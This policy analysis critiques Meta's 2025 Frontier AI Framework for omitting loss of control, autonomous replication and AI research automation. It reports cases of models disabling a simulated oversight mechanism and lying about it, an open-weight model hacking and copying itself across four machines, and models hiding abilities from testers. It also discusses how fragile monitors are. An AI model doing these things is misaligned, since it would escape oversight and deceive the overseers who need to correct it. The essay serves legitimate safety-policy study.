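# Misalignment, Autonomy and AI Self-Improvement Risks Missing from Meta's Frontier AI Framework

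## Meta's framework and the three risks it left out

The *Frontier AI Framework*, published on 3 February 2025, set rules for developing and releasing Meta's most advanced AI models (Meta, 2025). It set limits for two kinds of danger: cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons. In both, the concern was misuse, meaning harm that a person causes by using an AI system as a tool.

Critics objected that Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which applied from February 2025 to April 2026, left out loss of control (people losing the ability to direct or shut down an AI system), autonomous replication (an AI system copying itself to other computers and keeping itself running without human help) and the automation of AI research. Some linked the gap to how Meta's leaders had dismissed misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims that their developers and users did not intend. Meta has since replaced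 the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which includes loss of control as a third area of risk.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for handling severe risks from its AI models. The developer chooses which risks to cover, describes a threshold for each, and tests its models during training and before release. It also states in advance how it will respond if a model crosses a threshold, which could include adding safeguards, withholding the model or halting its development. Deciding this early is useful because a company with a finished and expensive model has strong reasons to find the risks acceptable.

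Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had such documents by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), and another 13 companies, including Meta, had signalled that they would publish theirs by February 2025.

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations, including Meta, had agreed to a list of voluntary commitments. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory was to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, explain how the company had chosen them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It also had to set out what the company would do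 if a model reached a threshold. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold.

The commitments did not list the risks that a framework had to cover. The UK government's press release gave one example of what companies might examine, the misuse of technology by bad actors. The commitments themselves ask companies to consider "foreseeable use and misuse", which is wider but still leaves the choice of dangers to the company. It is therefore hard to argue that Meta broke the letter of its promise by writing about misuse alone, and the complaint about the omission is better read as a complaint about Meta's judgement.

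Meta published its framework a week before the AI Action Summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Meta's announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, described the framework as in line with the Seoul commitment. Three days later, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, responded with *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), which commended Meta for keeping its word but noted that the company had not acted entirely by choice.

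### The six outcomes the 2025 framework covered

Meta built the 2025 framework around what it called catastrophic outcomes, meaning large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harms that could result from access to an advanced model. For each outcome, it described one or more threat scenarios, which are ways a model could help cause the harm. Six outcomes met Meta's four criteria for inclusion.

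| Area | Outcome | What the threat scenario describes |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1 | Automated break-in, from start to finish, to a well-protected corporate network | Ransoming a company or stealing its critical secrets, far more cheaply or quickly than before |
| Cyber 2 | Automated discovery and exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them | Finding flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more |
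| Cyber 3 | Widespread economic damage through long-running fraud and scams at scale | Automating a scam from the first contact with the victim to the movement of the money |
| Chemical and biological 1 | Spread of known medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill | Small cells gaining the skills for complex chemical and biological work |
| Chemical and biological 2 | Spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, to highly skilled people | A well-resourced group producing such an agent at scale, or upgrading a weaker one |
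| Chemical and biological 3 | Development of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities | A group with extensive resources speeding up work on a novel agent |

Every scenario describes a task that someone wants done. Meta's glossary applies this to threat scenarios in general, defining them as descriptions of how "different threat actors" might achieve a catastrophic outcome. Meta rated a model as moderate, high or critical risk based on its results against the scenarios. It could release a model at moderate risk, would not release one at high risk, and would stop developing one at critical risk if it could not reduce the danger. A danger missing from the list of scenarios had no threshold of its own, so it could not trigger any of these measures until Meta added it.

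Meta stated that the framework did not reflect the full range of risks it assessed, so people at the company may still have been studying loss of control. Meta also wrote that it might add outcomes later, including ones in "entirely novel risk domains". In the meantime, it had not told the public what level of loss-of-control risk would lead it to hold a model back. That mattered more than it might have at another company because Meta intended to keep releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A developer cannot recall those parameters once other people have copies.

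The Center for AI Policy objected that the framework "exclusively focuses on misuse risk". The group found this strange when experts expected 2025 to be a year of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and it wrote that Meta had neglected to consider how agents could lead to catastrophe. That last claim is slightly too strong, because the first and third cyber outcomes involve agents that run an intrusion or a scam from end to end. In both, though, the agent works for the attacker. The 2025 framework had no outcome in which an agent acts against the wishes of everyone, including the person who started it.

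### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

In misuse, the model does what its user wants, and the harm comes from the user's aims. For example, a fraudster might have a model hold long, affectionate conversations with hundreds of victims and then ask them for money. Developers can respond by training the model to refuse, blocking the user, or withholding the model from the public.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, defines misalignment as an AI system's propensity for behaviour that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users or society. In one of its examples, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a simple game. The coin always sat in the same spot during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned to seek a location instead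 of the coin, which nobody could have detected while the coin stayed put. In another experiment, human feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing people that it was right, without making it right more often.

Under the definition Meta adopted in 2026, loss of control is a state in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could have a large effect on the real world, and have no feasible way of regaining control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes two routes to this state. People may cede control passively by handing over more and more decisions, or AI systems may actively undermine the measures meant to control them.

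Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but either can occur without the other. The coin-seeking agent's makers could switch it off at any time, even though it was misaligned. Conversely, a society could depend on AI systems so heavily that it could no longer overrule them, even if no system's aims conflicted with anyone's.

For the active route, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions. A system must be capable of undermining control, have a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and be deployed somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The severe scenarios remain hypothetical, so concrete examples show only parts of them. In one set of laboratory tests, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements about what they had done. These results are decent evidence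 of capability but weaker evidence of propensity, because the instruction pushed the models towards ignoring limits.

Experts disagree widely about how much this matters. Some think human extinction is a plausible result. Others think AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. According to the report's February 2026 assessment, AI systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

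Under its 2025 framework, Meta was to keep a high-risk model inside the company and limit access to a core research team. This is a sensible defence against misuse by fraudsters and weapon-makers, but it does much less against loss of control, where the danger comes from the model itself. Meta now accepts this, writing in its 2026 framework that loss of control may be about as likely with a model that only its own staff use as with one it has released.

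### Autonomous replication and AI research automation

Autonomous replication is a capability that matters for loss of control because shutting down one copy of a system achieves little if others are running elsewhere. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on testing for severe risks, defines it strictly. The system must, without human supervision, set up a complete, working replica of itself on other machines, including its trained parameters, application code and software environment.

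*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, a single prompt. The model broke into a vulnerable machine and installed a working copy of itself, which then did the same to the next machine. The chain ran across four machines on three continents with no further human involvement. The model is small enough to run on consumer-grade hardware.

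It is less clear how far this result extends beyond the laboratory. The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* treats a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously. It treats another 2025 study, in which Black and colleagues tested the component tasks one by one, as weak evidence that they cannot. Neither study showed a model sustaining itself through a realistic series of obstacles, such as acquiring resources, evading detection and scaling up its computing power. The four-machine chain shows that a model can copy itself from one vulnerable computer to another, but not that the copies could pay for their computing or survive a determined effort to remove them.

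AI research automation, also called AI self-improvement, means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers. For example, a model might propose changes to how its developer trains models, run the experiments, read the results and so produce a better successor, which then takes over the same job. This can be dangerous even if nobody intends harm and the model is not misaligned. If new capabilities arrive faster than the developer can test for them, the developer may deploy a system it does not understand, and any misalignment in that system is more likely to go unnoticed. The 2025 framework mentioned automated AI research only as something that might enhance a model's other capabilities.

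Harm caused by a person and harm caused by an AI system can overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that somebody might deliberately design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, and the chain of copies across three continents also began with a person typing a prompt. If a criminal launched such a chain to hold companies to ransom and then found that it would not stop, the break-ins would be misuse. The 2025 framework had an outcome that could cover the break-ins, but none for the criminal's loss of control over the chain.

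### Timeline

- **21 May 2024:** Meta and 15 other organisations agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul.
- **3 February 2025:** Meta publishes the *Frontier AI Framework*, which covers cyber risks and chemical and biological risks.
- **6 February 2025:** The Center for AI Policy objects that the framework deals only with misuse.
- **10 February 2025:** The AI Action Summit, the deadline for the Seoul signatories' frameworks, opens in Paris.
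- **7 April 2026:** Meta's change log gives this date for version 2, which renames the document the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and adds loss of control.
- **8 April 2026:** Meta announces the new framework alongside a safety report on its model Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) reports the model's release and Meta's statement that it evaluated Muse Spark under the updated framework before deployment.

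## How the 2025 framework decided which risks counted

Meta chose its six outcomes through what it called an "outcomes-led approach", starting from the disasters it wanted to prevent and working backwards to the abilities a model would need to help cause them. Some other developers had started from abilities, setting a threshold at a certain level of skill in biology, for example. Meta preferred to start from outcomes partly because the same ability can serve good and bad ends, so finding it in a model is weak evidence of danger. It also reasoned that abilities change with every new model, while the disasters worth preventing stay much the same.

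### From outcome to test

For scams, Meta first named the outcome, widespread economic damage from long-running fraud. It then described a threat scenario in which criminals automate "pig butchering", a fraud that begins with weeks of friendly or romantic messages and ends with the theft of the victim's savings. Before testing began, Meta used the scenario to identify the enabling capabilities. These are the abilities a model must have for the scenario to succeed, such as completing long tasks unaided, using websites and software tools.

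Meta's staff would first examine an early version of a model to see whether it had all the enabling capabilities for a scenario. If it lacked any of them, they would continue training and monitoring it. If it had them all, they would test whether the model could make the scenario happen. If it could, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers that could stop the scenario from leading to disaster. Meta would add any barrier it found to the framework as a new scenario, and the model could then move from critical to high risk.

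Meta could use so few scenarios because it chose ones that were essential steps on the path to disaster. If nobody can complete such a step with the model's help, the disaster cannot happen by that path, and testers do not have to simulate the rest. This is a sound and efficient way to rule out a danger, but it only works for paths that someone has already identified.

To find new paths, Meta planned periodic workshops with its own staff and, where relevant, outside experts. It would hold an extra exercise for any model it expected to go significantly beyond the current frontier. A new danger could therefore enter the framework at any time, provided the participants recognised it as the kind of danger they were looking for.

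### The four criteria

An outcome had to meet all four of these criteria:

| Criterion | What it required in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Plausible | There is a causal path to the outcome, with at least one scenario along it that testers can simulate |
| Catastrophic | The effects are large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible |
| Net new | Nobody can currently bring about the outcome at that scale, by that actor or for that cost with existing tools and resources |
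| Instantaneous or irremediable | The catastrophic effects arrive at once, or are inevitable because no feasible remedy exists |

These criteria are fairly ordinary for the industry. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that counts Meta among its members, lists nearly the same four features for risks that belong in a safety framework. The main difference is in how they define plausibility. The Forum says a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely, and that a bad enough outcome justifies including it. Meta required that someone could trace the path to the outcome and simulate part of it, regardless of probability. Its framework could therefore include an unlikely disaster with a clear mechanism but not a likelier one with a vague mechanism.

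Meta wrote that the framework's approach let it concentrate on the most urgent outcomes instead of spreading its efforts across "a wide range of theoretical risks" from capabilities that its technology might never plausibly have. It did not name these risks or publish a list of the dangers it had rejected and the criterion each had failed.

Outside reviewers' scores reflect this gap. *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) is part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It gave Meta 0% for justifying its exclusions, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind 10% each. Yet Meta's overall score for identifying risks was 33%, the highest of the five companies. Meta got only 25% for covering the risks known from the literature and 0% for searching for unknown ones, so its lead must have come from the rest of the score. *Evaluating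 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied a very similar scheme to 12 companies, and there the remaining part is risk modelling, or working out how a danger turns into harm. Meta seems to have analysed the dangers on its list well without adequately explaining why it left others out.

### The threat actor in the definitions

The restriction to misuse came mostly from the glossary. The four criteria do not mention misuse, and only "net new" refers to an actor. The glossary defined threat modelling as identifying how "different threat actors could leverage frontier AI" to produce catastrophic outcomes, and threat scenarios also depended on such actors. Enabling capabilities were those essential to a scenario, and risk thresholds depended on how far a model helped someone carry it out. A danger with no threat actor therefore had no scenario, no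 capabilities to test for and no threshold.

Meta did not define "threat actor", but its wording makes it hard to argue that the term includes AI systems. Meta divided actors into state and non-state, and into high-skilled and low-skilled, and described them as people or groups who use a model. Meta was plainer in its announcement on the day of publication, which described the exercises as a way to anticipate how actors "might seek to misuse frontier AI".

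Suppose an engineer had come to one of Meta's workshops with a scenario in which a model, during ordinary work, disables the software that monitors it. To fit the definition, the engineer would have had to add a saboteur who told the model to do so. That would have turned the scenario into misuse and removed the worrying part, which was that the model acted without being told to.

Meta's later edits support this interpretation. In 2026, Meta redefined threat scenarios as descriptions of how a model might contribute to a catastrophic outcome, with no actor in the definition. It also limited its remarks about state and non-state actors to scenarios "involving human threat actors", a phrase in which "human" would have been redundant in the 2025 text.

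### A worked example: a model that copies itself and resists shutdown

One test of the criteria is how they would have applied if a model had copied itself to outside servers and resisted shutdown without being told to do either.

The path to escape is easy to sketch. The model gains access to its own parameters, moves them to a machine that its developer does not control, starts a copy there, and keeps that copy running when people try to stop it. Testers can build a closed network and see how far a model gets. The criterion did not require any model to succeed, and Meta stressed that even its six chosen outcomes did not reflect what its models could do at the time. The later stages are much less clear, because nobody can predict what the copies would do after escaping. But Meta's method required testers to simulate only an essential part of the path, and escape is such a part. The example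 therefore passes as "plausible", with some doubt about the later stages.

The example fits the "catastrophic" criterion less well. On a strict reading it fails, because a copy of a model on a rented server is a nuisance that becomes a disaster only through its later actions. For a sense of scale, the Frontier Model Forum cites Britain's National Risk Register, which reserves "catastrophic" for events that kill more than 1,000 people or cost tens of billions of pounds.

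Meta applied the criterion less strictly to cyberattacks, however. Its first cyber outcome required only a break-in at one well-protected corporate network, which is a serious crime but hardly a devastating harm to humanity. Meta presumably reasoned that a model that could do this once could do it many times. By the same reasoning, a self-copying model would also meet the criterion. In 2026, Meta tightened the cyber outcome to require that the attack cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, which suggests it had noticed how loose the original was.

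Whether the example is "net new" depends on the date, and in February 2025 it would have qualified. Computer worms have copied themselves between machines since the 1980s, and some are hard to remove, but they follow fixed instructions. A program that could plan how to evade the people trying to delete it would have been new.

The baseline could move because Meta, in describing how it measured the help a model gives, counted existing AI models among the resources people already have. Under that approach, once any company's model can copy itself, the next model with the same ability adds nothing new. After the 2026 experiment in which a small open-weight model spread across four machines, the weaker versions of the outcome would arguably have dropped out of scope. The Frontier Model Forum describes a related problem, "risk creep", in which many models each add a small amount of risk and the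 total keeps growing even though no single model crosses a threshold. Meta stopped the baseline from moving in 2026 by comparing the outcome with what people could achieve without access to general-purpose AI.

The result also depended on how precisely someone described the outcome. A commenter on a forum post about the release, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, pointed out that attackers have already made biological weapons, as the anthrax attacks showed. A new model can therefore be "essential" to such an attack only at a particular price or speed, and by that standard almost any saving of time or money would qualify. The commenter concluded that this left little room between high and critical risk. A self-copying model raises a different problem, because Meta's wording compared outcomes by scale, actor and cost, and there is no actor to compare when a model copies itself.

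The remaining criterion is that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". The example is not instantaneous, since copies take time to spread and more time to do damage. It is irremediable only if the resistance to shutdown works, so that administrators cannot find the copies and wipe the machines. In that case it meets the criterion almost by definition, because people have lost control and have no feasible way of regaining it. The criterion does exclude a slow handover of decisions to AI systems, a kind of loss of control that people could still reverse for years. Meta acknowledges in its 2026 framework that harms which unfold gradually may not meet all four criteria, and leaves them to its other safety processes.

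Under the criteria alone, the outcome was a borderline case, and Meta could have included it by specifying that the copies survive and cause large-scale harm. But the definition of a threat scenario excluded it outright. The best evidence that the criteria did not require the omission is that Meta added loss of control in 2026 even though it kept all four criteria and substantially reworded only "net new".

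That evidence is limited because Meta had to apply the criteria differently to include loss of control, in what it calls a "relatively distinct approach". The new outcomes are failures of the means of control, such as losing the ability to monitor a model, and Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. Under a strict reading of "catastrophic", including these outcomes depends heavily on that assumption. Meta could have made the same assumption in 2025, though the old criteria arguably discouraged it. Even in 2026, Meta left autonomous replication among the risks that need more study, so the example as worded here would still not have its own threshold.

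### Deception as a fault in the tests

The 2025 framework mentioned deception once, in passing, when discussing how Meta prepared its tests. Meta wrote that it wanted the results to accurately reflect how a model would perform in use, which included accounting for "capabilities that might undermine reliability of results, such as deception".

Meta's framework correctly treated deception as a problem for testing, but only as a source of error in measuring other capabilities. If a model answers biology questions badly on purpose, for example, its score will be too low, and the testers need to know. Deception appeared in none of the threat scenarios or their example capabilities, so evidence of it could not move a model from one risk threshold to another.

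If Meta's staff had caught a model hiding its knowledge of biology, they would have improved the test and measured again. If the corrected score showed that the model still knew too little to help a weapon-maker, the framework would have rated it moderate risk and allowed its release. The model's willingness to deceive its developers would not have affected the rating. Meta might still have stopped the release for other reasons, but the published framework did not require it to.

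The first stage of testing was especially vulnerable to this problem because it looked for the absence of abilities, and a hidden ability looks the same as a missing one. Stelling and colleagues count such concealment among the reasons AI may need more proactive risk management than older high-risk industries. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes a related point about Meta's wording. It appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of disaster from superintelligent AI. Meta wrote of thresholds that prompt particular measures, but the essay adds that the measures follow only if test results indicate that a model may have reached the threshold. Tests show the minimum a model can do, and a model that deceives its testers widens the gap between that minimum and its full abilities.

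### The objections of February 2025

The definitions above support the Center for AI Policy's complaint that the framework covered only misuse. Its complaint that Meta ignored agents was slightly too broad, for the reasons given in the previous section.

The Center for AI Policy also objected to the bar for reaching a threshold. It criticized the unclear requirement that a model "uniquely enable" a scenario, and the search for all the enabling capabilities at once. The group argued that a model that helped with one important step would escape some safeguards. This is partly right. The framework required the full set of capabilities before testing whether a model could carry out a scenario, and so before a critical rating. A high rating required only significant help towards a scenario and was enough to block a release. The objection is therefore stronger against Meta's rule for stopping development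 than against its rule for withholding a model.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes regular commentary on AI, objected to the method itself. Mowshowitz argued that if AI systems undermine human control, or pretend to share their developers' aims while steering their own training, that is already a serious problem, and that asking how it leads to one specific catastrophe is the wrong question.

There is good reason to treat loss of control as an emergency even when nobody can say what harm will follow. People rely on control to correct every other failure, so a developer that can no longer monitor or stop a capable model has lost its means of responding to whatever happens next, including things that nobody predicted. Meta later came close to agreeing. In 2026, it wrote that many of the harms from loss of control "may not be reasonably foreseeable", and that it would therefore assess the means of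 control instead of trying to list the harms.

Requiring a path still had a purpose, because without some such requirement a company could put any odd behaviour on the list. A chatbot that ignores a formatting instruction has, in a trivial sense, escaped its user's control, but no one should halt development over that. Mowshowitz's argument shows that the path need not end in a particular disaster, but a developer still has to show which means of control could fail and how it would notice the failure.

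Mowshowitz also complained that Meta's criteria allowed a danger to be dismissed either as too theoretical or as something people could already do by other means. This is too strong as a general criticism, because six outcomes met the criteria, but it fits the self-copying model better. The period in which self-copying would count as a risk could be short, because the danger looks theoretical until a model can do it and is no longer net new once one has.

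Meta's plan to release open-weight models made all of these weaknesses more serious. A real strength of Meta's testing was that it tried to account for the tools an attacker might add to a model and considered how Meta planned to release it. But Meta looked to the tools in "the current ecosystem", and it could lower a model's rating if some barrier to disaster remained. Both judgements could become outdated during the years that a released model stays available, and Meta cannot take the model back if the barrier later falls. Mowshowitz argued that the company should have asked which barriers would last.

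The moving baseline creates a similar problem. *Meta Frontier AI Framework* noted that Meta could release a dangerous model if an existing model, as deployed by its developer, was already dangerous in the same ways. Deployment matters because a closed lab can add monitoring to its model or switch it off, so that model's existence is a poor reason to release a similar one that nobody can switch off. Mowshowitz feared that Meta would use this reason. Under the framework, Meta would consider the planned form of release, which might have prevented this, but the wording left Meta to decide.

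If an openly released model stole its own parameters, that would add little, since people will already have copied it to thousands of machines. But the developer cannot shut down all the copies, and anyone can remove the safeguards. Such theft therefore matters less than it would for a closed lab's model, and how the model behaves unsupervised matters more.

Meta's counterargument was that openness helps it anticipate risks because outsiders can assess its models independently. Outsiders do find problems that a company misses, but when a danger cannot be undone, much of this help comes after the release decision it was meant to inform.

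### How well Meta's reasons hold up

Meta never published a specific defence of leaving loss of control out of its 2025 framework, but four of the general reasons it gave for keeping its list of risks short are relevant to the omission.

Meta's main reason was that cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons were the most urgent dangers, and that a company with limited staff and time should deal with those first. Meta added in its announcement that this focus would protect national security while promoting innovation. Safety frameworks are supposed to be selective, and few people would object to Meta spending most of its effort on biological weapons in early 2025.

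Meta's priorities explain why it worked on other risks first better than they explain why it didn't mention loss of control. Meta could have added a page naming loss of control as a danger under study, with no threshold yet, as it now does for several risks. The industry was also moving towards including the subject. In June 2025, four months after Meta published, the Frontier Model Forum listed "advanced autonomous behavior" as one of three areas on which consensus was emerging, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The category included systems that act against human intentions and systems that rapidly improve themselves. The Forum said that every member's framework included at least two of the three areas, which Meta's did without covering autonomy.

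The second reason, and the strongest of the four, was that Meta wanted risks it could test. Meta said its plausibility criterion was meant to ensure "an implementable, evidence-led approach". The Forum's report describes autonomous behaviour as entirely novel and without established methods of assessment. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' safeguards against loss of control remained "vastly underdeveloped" in late 2025, and that most companies described open research questions instead of measures. A company that added these risks to its framework in February 2025 would have had few tests or safeguards to describe.

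Even so, Meta did not hold its own six outcomes to a high standard of measurement. Meta admitted in footnotes that the science of evaluation could not yet give definitive numbers for whether a model had enough of the enabling capabilities or how much it would help an attacker, so it relied on expert judgement for both. If that was good enough for biological weapons, it could have served for a first attempt at assessing monitoring and shutdown risks, parts of which testers can simulate more safely than a biological attack. The difficulty of measurement is a reason to set rough, provisional thresholds rather than none.

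Being hard to test is also a poor reason to leave a risk out of a framework, because it doesn't show that the risk is small. Collman and colleagues compare a safety framework to a plan for crossing a minefield, which should cover the mines people can detect, ways to detect more, and ways to avoid those they still can't detect. They argue that most frameworks deal mainly with the first. They make the same objection to Anthropic, which had left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough.

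Collman and colleagues also ask for numerical estimates of total risk, including the risk from dangers nobody has thought of. They accept that such numbers would mostly be guesses, and people who do not share their pessimism may doubt that the guesses would help. Their narrower point does not depend on the numbers, and it is especially strong for loss of control, because a developer that waits for good evidence may not get it until an accident happens. Stelling and colleagues observe that irreversible harm would leave little opportunity to learn from mistakes.

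Meta's third point was that experts disagreed considerably about how AI capabilities would develop and how soon. Meta offered this as context for its threat modelling, so it may be unfair to treat it as a full argument for the omission, but as an argument it is weak. A threshold is a conditional promise that the company will take certain steps if a model shows a certain ability. Such a promise requires little if the ability never appears, so it suits a danger whose timing is in dispute. The Frontier Model Forum makes this case for thresholds in general, calling them particularly valuable for risks that have not yet materialised. Google DeepMind faced the same disagreement and, in the week that Meta published, added to its own framework the danger of models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. The strongest evidence against the argument is that Meta repeated its sentence about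 expert disagreement word for word in the 2026 document that added loss of control.

Meta kept its promise to update the list, adding loss of control after 14 months, which is not especially slow for a corporate policy. But the promise offered little protection in the meantime. Meta had set no date for reviewing the list. A test result required a new threat-modelling exercise only if it showed that a model could carry out a scenario already in the framework, so signs that a model was escaping control would not have triggered one. Meta's workshops could have identified new dangers, but its definition of threat modelling focused them on human attackers. Stelling and colleagues found that this weakness was common, with most companies scoring close to zero on commitments to search for unknown risks. Loss of control, however, was a known risk that people had been writing about for years, and Meta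 had to change its definitions before it could include it.

### Versions 1.0 and 1.1

This section examines the wording of version 1.1 of the 2025 framework, and there is no sign that version 1.0 differed on these points. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, dates version 1.1 to 3 February 2025, the day Meta first published the framework. In that version, Meta still called the document its "first iteration".

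Quotations from the first release closely match version 1.1. The comment on *Meta Frontier AI Framework* gives the "net new" criterion and the definitions of high and critical risk in the same words. The Center for AI Policy quoted the phrase about uniquely enabling a scenario three days after publication. Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* quotes the condition that Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the "proposed deployment context", which is also in version 1.1. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps an index called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, the index had a "last updated" entry for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but none for Meta.

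None of these early quotations comes from the glossary, so the definition of threat modelling may have changed. A substantial change is unlikely, because Meta's announcement on 3 February already described the exercises in terms of actors who misuse AI.

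## How the 2025 framework treated AI that automates AI research

Meta mentioned automated AI research in only one sentence of the 2025 framework. In section 4.2, on testing, it wrote that it would account for "enabling capabilities, such as automated AI R&D", because they might make it easier to enhance a model. In the previous sentence, Meta said it planned to test each model in a form that allowed for the tools a particular attacker might add.

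Together, the two sentences meant that testers should assume a more capable model than the one they were testing. Suppose a model fails a test of breaking into corporate networks but is good at machine-learning research. A criminal who downloads it could have it write better tools for itself, create hacking exercises and retrain a copy on them. The copy might then pass the test that the original failed. Testers who ignored this possibility would underestimate the cyber risk, so the precaution was sensible, especially for a company that let anyone download and retrain its models.

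But under this rule, research ability could raise a model's rating only for cyber or chemical and biological misuse. Meta set no threshold for research automation itself, and did not explain how testers should account for research ability or how much it would change a rating. Under the published thresholds, a model that could do all the work of Meta's AI researchers would have counted as a moderate risk, fit for release, as long as it gave no significant help with the listed attacks.

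Mowshowitz mocked this approach in February 2025. On his reading, Meta would not worry about a future version of Llama, its family of models, just because it could automate AI research. Meta would consider that ability only when asking whether the model's improved successors might assist a cyberattack. Mowshowitz implied that a developer whose model is good enough at research to affect that assessment already has a bigger problem. He also complained more generally that Meta's approach could exclude anything that is not catastrophic in itself but leads to catastrophe later.

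Meta took this approach because it rated models by the disasters they could help cause, not by their abilities alone. Automating research is an ability, and it doesn't directly hurt anyone. If it led to a more dangerous model, Meta would test that model for cyber and weapons risks. This is the best defence of the clause, but it assumes that testing can keep up with the models that automated research produces.

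### Why faster research could be a danger in itself

The main argument for a separate threshold is that if AI systems do much of the research, worrying abilities will arrive closer together, leaving less time to prepare for each. At the pace of human research, months or years usually pass between one such ability and the next. Developers use that time to write tests and train safeguards, software companies use it to fix flaws, and governments use it to make rules.

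Testing is likely to suffer early. To build a good test, people have to identify the danger, write tasks that are hard enough, measure how well human experts do on them, and check whether a low score reflects the model's inability or a badly run test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

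Lermen argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automated research produces information faster and in greater volume than humans can oversee. One proposed remedy is to have software monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but Lermen considers such monitors fragile and doubts they will work on future systems.

Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026, according to company figures in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Its monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000 before the agent could act. A second system, which checks actions afterwards, flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those went to a human reviewer. Sorting by machine is reasonable when most flags are false alarms, but it meant that people saw only about one flagged transcript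 in 2,000, and their understanding of what the agents were doing depended on other AI systems selecting the right ones.

A developer's staff can use a new model for research inside the company before the public has access to it. A misaligned model may then be writing the code, preparing the data or running the tests for its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, might increase the risk of people losing control. Lermen adds that each better model speeds up the research that produces the next one.

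### Measures that bore mainly on release

Most of Meta's measures in 2025 restricted who could access a model. Limiting a high-risk model to a core research team does little to prevent research automation, because those researchers are the people most likely to use it to develop its successor.

For models it did not plan to release, Meta would test how well the safeguards withstood hostile prompts, taking into account that fewer people could use the model. Considering the number of users makes sense for misuse, because fewer users mean fewer potential criminals. But when AI automates research, one team with a lot of computing power may matter more than a million ordinary users.

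Meta's glossary counted internal deployment as a form of release, so "do not release" could be read strictly as covering the company's own use of a model. The rest of the text makes that reading difficult, because the rule for high-risk models referred to external release and expressly let the research team keep access. Only a critical rating would have stopped development, and a model could receive one only through one of the cyber or weapons scenarios.

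Suppose, for illustration, that a company tests its models every six months and progress becomes three times faster. Each test then has to cover 6 × 3 = 18 months of progress at the old rate. To keep the amount of progress between tests the same as before, the company would have to test every two months.

| Pace of progress | Progress between six-monthly tests, in months at the old rate | Interval needed to keep the original gap |
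|---|---|---|
| Old rate | 6 | 6 months |
| Twice as fast | 12 | 3 months |
| Three times as fast | 18 | 2 months |

Meta tested an early version of each model and typically repeated the tests near the end of training, rather than testing on a fixed schedule, so developing models faster would have led to more frequent tests. That solves part of the problem, but people would still need just as much time to invent new tests and interpret surprising results. AI systems could help with this work, though a developer would then be relying on them to examine their own successors.

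### What Meta said about self-improving AI

Six months after Meta published the framework, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opened a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence* (30 July 2025), by writing that the company had "begun to see glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement slow but undeniable, and wrote that superintelligence, generally understood as AI far more capable than people, was now in sight.

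Zuckerberg gave no examples or measurements. The "glimpses" could have been models producing some of their own training data, which is a fairly ordinary technique, or agents designing and running experiments, which would be much more significant. The letter was mainly about what people would do with the finished technology. Zuckerberg contrasted Meta's plan to give everyone a personal superintelligence with the views of others in the industry who, he wrote, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work.

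The letter discusses danger only briefly. Zuckerberg expected superintelligence to raise "novel safety concerns" and promised that Meta would be rigorous about reducing the risks and careful about what it released openly. As in the framework, the only specific precaution was about release. Zuckerberg did not connect the safety concerns to the systems that were improving themselves.

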